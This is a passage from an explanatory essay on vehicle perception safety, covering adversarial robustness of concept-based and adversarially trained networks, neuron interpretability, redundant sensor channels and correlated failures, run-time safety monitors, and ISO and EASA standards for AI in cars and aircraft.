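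Limiting each part's influence is of little use unless the number of parts an attacker can reach is also limited. A concept score usually has a fixed maximum, so one false concept can do only limited harm. But each concept detector normally takes the whole picture as input, so a single patch might change all 112 scores. In PatchGuard, the same patch could reach only 36 of the 676 regions.

A network's concept scores also don't necessarily measure what their names describe. Sinha and colleagues cite one study in which the scores carried information unrelated to their names, and another in which the pixels that influenced a concept's score were not where the concept appeared in the picture.

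Later tests of overall robustness gave mixed results. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) attacked networks through a program that generates pictures of birds. The bottleneck network did better than an ordinary one when the attack altered the generator's internal code for a picture, but worse when it altered the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also covers attacks that change the concept scores directly, and describes networks as especially susceptible to them. Changing the scores directly requires access to the software, so someone with only a printed sticker can't do it.

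### The cost of adversarial training

Developers can also make a network more robust by training it on attacked pictures, which doesn't make any part of it legible. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much accuracy networks lose on unattacked pictures when trained this way. The study covers 186 networks, published up to 2024, from a public ranking that tests each network with the same four attacks.

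| Average for the networks in Bunzel's study | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Percentage points lost to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8-level budget | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8-level budget | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4-level budget | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The last column compares each network with a normally trained one of the same or a similar design. The designs match exactly for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches reduces the loss to 14.0 points.

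The most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was trained adversarially, correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of pictures attacked with changes of 8 brightness levels. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures. The 75.28% figure is not a proven minimum, and a better attack could lower it.

### Are ordinary networks already legible?

Researchers may not need special designs if ordinary networks already contain legible parts. Many researchers had given up on interpreting a network's internal units, called neurons, individually. Anthropic (2023) wrote that a neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

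In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. The essay attributes much of the confusion in InceptionV1 to faults in its design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

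Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once. That study covered only language models, as did *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The direct evidence about vision therefore comes mainly from the retrained InceptionV1. Because that network had to be redesigned, it doesn't show that the vision networks in today's cars are equally legible.

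A network can also have readable neurons and still be too large to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a language model needs at each step to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Judging whether a neuron is interpretable is also risky. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Similarly, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that random mixtures of units seemed as interpretable as single units. A good explanation of a neuron should therefore predict the neuron's response to new pictures better than an explanation of a random mixture predicts the mixture's response.

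Even that wouldn't show how easily an attacker could activate the neuron. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), one original aim of such research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared. If a neuron responds to pedestrians in every ordinary photograph, its name is accurate, but a designer also needs to know whether a change of 4 brightness levels can switch it off. The retrained InceptionV1 would be a good model to test, because researchers could attack it directly and record how much each named neuron's activation changes.

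## Using a hand-engineered channel to back up a learned one

Engineers who can't be sure when a network will fail can run a second system beside it and compare their outputs. In a car, one channel might be a learned detector that recognises pedestrians, and the other might be hand-written software that uses radar, or the slightly different views of two cameras, to check whether anything solid lies ahead. The hand-engineered channel can be useful even if it is worse than the network overall, provided it detects the objects the network misses, so its value depends on how often the two fail together.

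### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same object is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

If the failures are independent, the second channel misses 1 in 1,000 of the objects that the first one misses, so both channels miss only 1 object in 1,000,000. If the second channel instead misses 5% of those objects, the combined rate is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. The second channel still cuts the number of misses by a factor of 20, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of 1,000.

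Shared misses also limit how much further improvements can help. If engineers halved the second channel's miss rate by fixing only its misses on objects that the first channel already detects, the number of objects missed by both would stay the same.

The number of false alarms depends on how the channels are combined. Suppose each channel also reports an object that isn't there in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and that these false alarms are independent.

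| Rule (invented example) | Objects missed, independent misses | Objects missed, 5% shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 checks |
| Brake if either channel sees something | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 checks |
| Brake only if both do | 1 in 500 | 1 in 513 | 1 in 100 million checks |

Braking whenever either channel detects something doubles the false alarms. At ten checks a second, the car would brake for nothing about every eight minutes, so real channels would have to be far better than these. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash, and Uber added the one-second pause in the Tempe car because it feared such braking.

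Adding a third channel and taking a majority vote would reduce both misses and false alarms. If the channels failed independently, the vote would miss about 3 objects in a million and raise about 3 false alarms in 100 million checks. If each pair of channels shared 5% of its misses, the vote would miss between 1 and 3 objects in 20,000, depending on how many of those objects all three channels missed.

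### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tried to get independent failures through N-version programming, in which people write the same program separately. The computer runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Working from one specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

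The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs overlapped far more than others. Each pair in this table has one program from each university.

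| Pair in Knight and Leveson's test | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| Programs 3 and 25 | 2,297 | 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| Programs 3 and 22 | 2,297 | 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| Programs 3 and 24 | 2,297 | 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup. Program 24 would have caught every failure of program 3. In each pair, different people at different universities wrote the two programs, so an engineer could not have told the good backup from the useless one by who wrote them.

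Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. At least two overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson also suggested that parts of any problem may be harder than the rest.

Two channels can miss the same objects simply because those objects are hard to see. Suppose 1% of objects are hard to see, and each channel misses 1 in 10 of those and none of the others. Each channel then misses 1 object in 1,000. Even if the channels miss hard objects independently of each other, both will miss 1 hard object in 100, or 1 object in 10,000 overall. A tenth of each channel's misses are shared, although the channels have no design mistake in common. A distant pedestrian in a dark coat, for example, could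 be hard for both an edge template and a network to detect.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and written by students. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The method has recently attracted new interest because language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

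### Do different sensors fail together?

A hand-engineered detector and a network differ more in how they work than 27 programs written to one specification do, so they may share fewer errors. But if both use the same camera, glare or darkness can hide a pedestrian from both. Noise computed to fool a network also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that use hand-engineered HOG features.

To work out the benefit of a backup, a carmaker needs to know how often the hand-engineered channel also misses what the network misses. Researchers seem to have published very little on this. The closest experiments compare networks with one another. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results in which networks doing the same task made correlated errors, even when they received different data. It cautions that the results don't apply directly to sensors as different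 as cameras, radar and lidar.

The case for combining such sensors rests mostly on physics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, distinguishes missed objects from "ghosts", which are reports of objects that aren't there. In heavy rain or fog, a camera may miss a car, while a lidar may report a ghost because its light bounces off particles in the air. Both sensors fail in the same weather but in different ways, so simultaneous misses may still be rare. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can cause errors that a camera is unlikely to make. This argument is reasonable, but fog can also weaken a lidar's signal enough to hide a real car, so both the lidar and the camera could miss it.

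Many cars combine data from all their sensors into a single picture of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that this loses the benefit of independence, and proposes two separate channels, each able to drive the car safely on its own.

Separate sensors can still depend on shared software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen or delayed picture can corrupt the data before the software combines it, and that poor calibration can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears to work. If the camera's assumed direction is off by one degree, the software will misplace a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost a metre. Shared software may also explain why the Honda and Mazda did not slow for reflective strips, despite having both a camera and radar.

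A carmaker could measure the overlap in misses on recorded drives. Among 100,000 labelled objects, each channel in the earlier example would miss about 100. If 5% of those misses were shared, both channels would miss about five of the same objects. If the misses were independent, the channels would probably share none. This test could reveal a large overlap but could not confirm independence. To show with 95% confidence that the channels share fewer than 1 miss per 1,000,000 objects, testers would need about 3 million objects with no shared misses.

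Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raise this problem for systems that must fail far less often. They conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to do so.

### A simple monitor over a complex system

A second channel can do less than the first and still back it up. In run-time monitoring, a simple, thoroughly checked component monitors a complex one and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common version called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, normally has control. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit, and if it is, a switch gives control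 to a simpler safety controller that engineers have verified.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 39 metres

to stop. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle in the car's path comes within 39 metres will prevent the collision, whatever the network does. An engineer can check this on paper, but it holds only if the road gives the expected grip and the monitor knows where the obstacle is.

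F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. It has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out during hard turns. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment so it would not interrupt pilots flying low on purpose.

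The F-16's monitor doesn't need vision because it can find hills on a stored map, but a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians because they move. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this a common difficulty, since many monitors need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that monitoring loses its purpose if the complex component needs as much assurance as the monitor. That would happen if the monitor relied on the network it was monitoring to detect what was ahead.

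A hand-engineered channel could give the monitor its own source of information. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar, with layers of monitors in which simpler or different systems check any that use machine learning. But thorough checks on a hand-written detector's code would show only that it follows its specification, which is not enough to make it trustworthy. The HOG detector presumably followed its specification when it mistook sea water for a car. Measuring distance is probably a better job for the hand-engineered channel than recognising objects, because "something solid is within 39 metres" is much easier to specify and test than "there is a pedestrian ahead".

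A simpler monitor also catches only some of the main system's errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concentrates on dangerous errors in position and speed. It gives about 3 metres per second as a typical difference in speed between a stationary and a moving pedestrian. Many people walk at about half that speed, so a monitor that ignored smaller errors could miss the mistake Uber's software made in Tempe when it repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary.

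Comparing channels is easiest when there is a safe response to any disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed too much for a set time, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A car on a motorway can't simply stop when its channels disagree, because stopping suddenly is dangerous too.

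### Should the main channel also be legible?

A monitor can limit the damage a network does without making the network easier to understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers often don't need an opaque model. Rudin objects to training one and then building a second model to explain it, because an explanation that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, and one that doesn't always match sometimes misleads people about what the original does.

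Rudin also argues that legible models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful. A few short rules based on facts such as age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, an opaque commercial tool used in American courts.

Pictures are harder because a single pixel means little by itself. Rudin's examples include networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and show which ones matched. But a learned network still computes the similarity, so only the final comparison is easy to follow. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. BagNet was less accurate than ordinary networks, but the part-based networks were more accurate. No fully legible detector is known to match learned ones on street scenes, so a carmaker can't yet follow Rudin's advice for the main channel without losing accuracy.

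Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that people use "interpretable" to mean several things. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each input and weight has a clear meaning, or that researchers understand how the training procedure behaves. Lipton points out that a linear model isn't always more interpretable than a deep network, because it may need heavily processed inputs to match the network's accuracy. For example, a linear classifier may take a Fisher vector of 40,960 numbers as its input.

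Lipton also asks what people mean when they say interpretability builds trust. If they only want confidence that a model will perform well, good test results should be enough. They may also care about which cases it gets wrong. A model that fails only where a person would fail may be a safe replacement for that person. By the same reasoning, it would be a poor backup, since a backup has to succeed where the main system fails.

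Others think performance matters more than legibility. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform and not insist on explanations of how they work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies largely the same statistical methods to learned and hand-written components, with extra care over problems such as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. Several failures of hand-engineered systems support this view, because people found them by running the systems even though the formulas were public.

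Bloomfield and Rushby reply that testing alone can't establish that failures are extremely rare. Engineers of critical systems often aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test a second. They normally rely on a near-complete understanding of the system to make up for the tests they can't run. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding isn't feasible for learned components, so they want simpler systems to guard those components.

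### What standards and regulators ask for

The main guidance for cars and aircraft focuses on evidence of safety and leaves much of the design to manufacturers. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers dangers that can arise in a car even when nothing has broken, such as an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.

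ISO 21448 tells manufacturers to look for a system's weaknesses and what triggers them, set criteria for acceptable risk, test both known and unknown situations, and monitor cars after sale. It covers hand-written and learned software, though it notes that these weaknesses are particularly relevant to machine learning. It also distinguishes weaknesses that are dangerous by themselves from those that are dangerous only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. A backup channel is meant to turn the first kind into the second. But the definition allows one condition, such as fog, to trigger both weaknesses, so dangerous combinations aren't necessarily rare.

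The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which another standard covers. Neither clearly covers an adversarial patch on a road sign, because the attacker changes the car's surroundings without breaking into its computer. The 2022 edition is still current, although ISO had begun work on a second edition by July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It requires manufacturers to justify their choice of AI method, look for gaps in their data, test the system against safety requirements and set out an argument that it is safe. An August draft included redundancy and interpretable internal features as advice in an appendix, not as requirements (ISO, 2024).

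*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an invented detector that must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. If misses in different frames were independent, the detector would miss a sign five times in a row only about once in 3 million tries. But frames of the same sign can share a cause of failure, such as a branch in front of it, just as two channels can. If testers pooled the frames from all signs, a detector that always missed one sign in 20 and always found the rest could still meet the 95% requirement.

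*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for each component. It says this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the limitations of deep networks. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and in October 2026 it registered the first part of a full series of standards to be called ISO 8800.

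The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within stated limits, that its training data represent the conditions it will meet, and that people can realistically oversee it. It also asks for explanations, but only at a level suited to how the system will be used. The latest final version of its guidance is Issue 02, from March 2024. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic) and covers operations with no person present. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications that would turn much of this guidance into formal regulatory material.

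The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association objects to "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or trace, and says that labelling a system "AI" doesn't justify a lower level of control.

EASA says that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. To get similar credit for a hand-engineered vision channel, a company would have to show that the channel detects the objects its network misses. It could not show this by counting the differences between the two designs.
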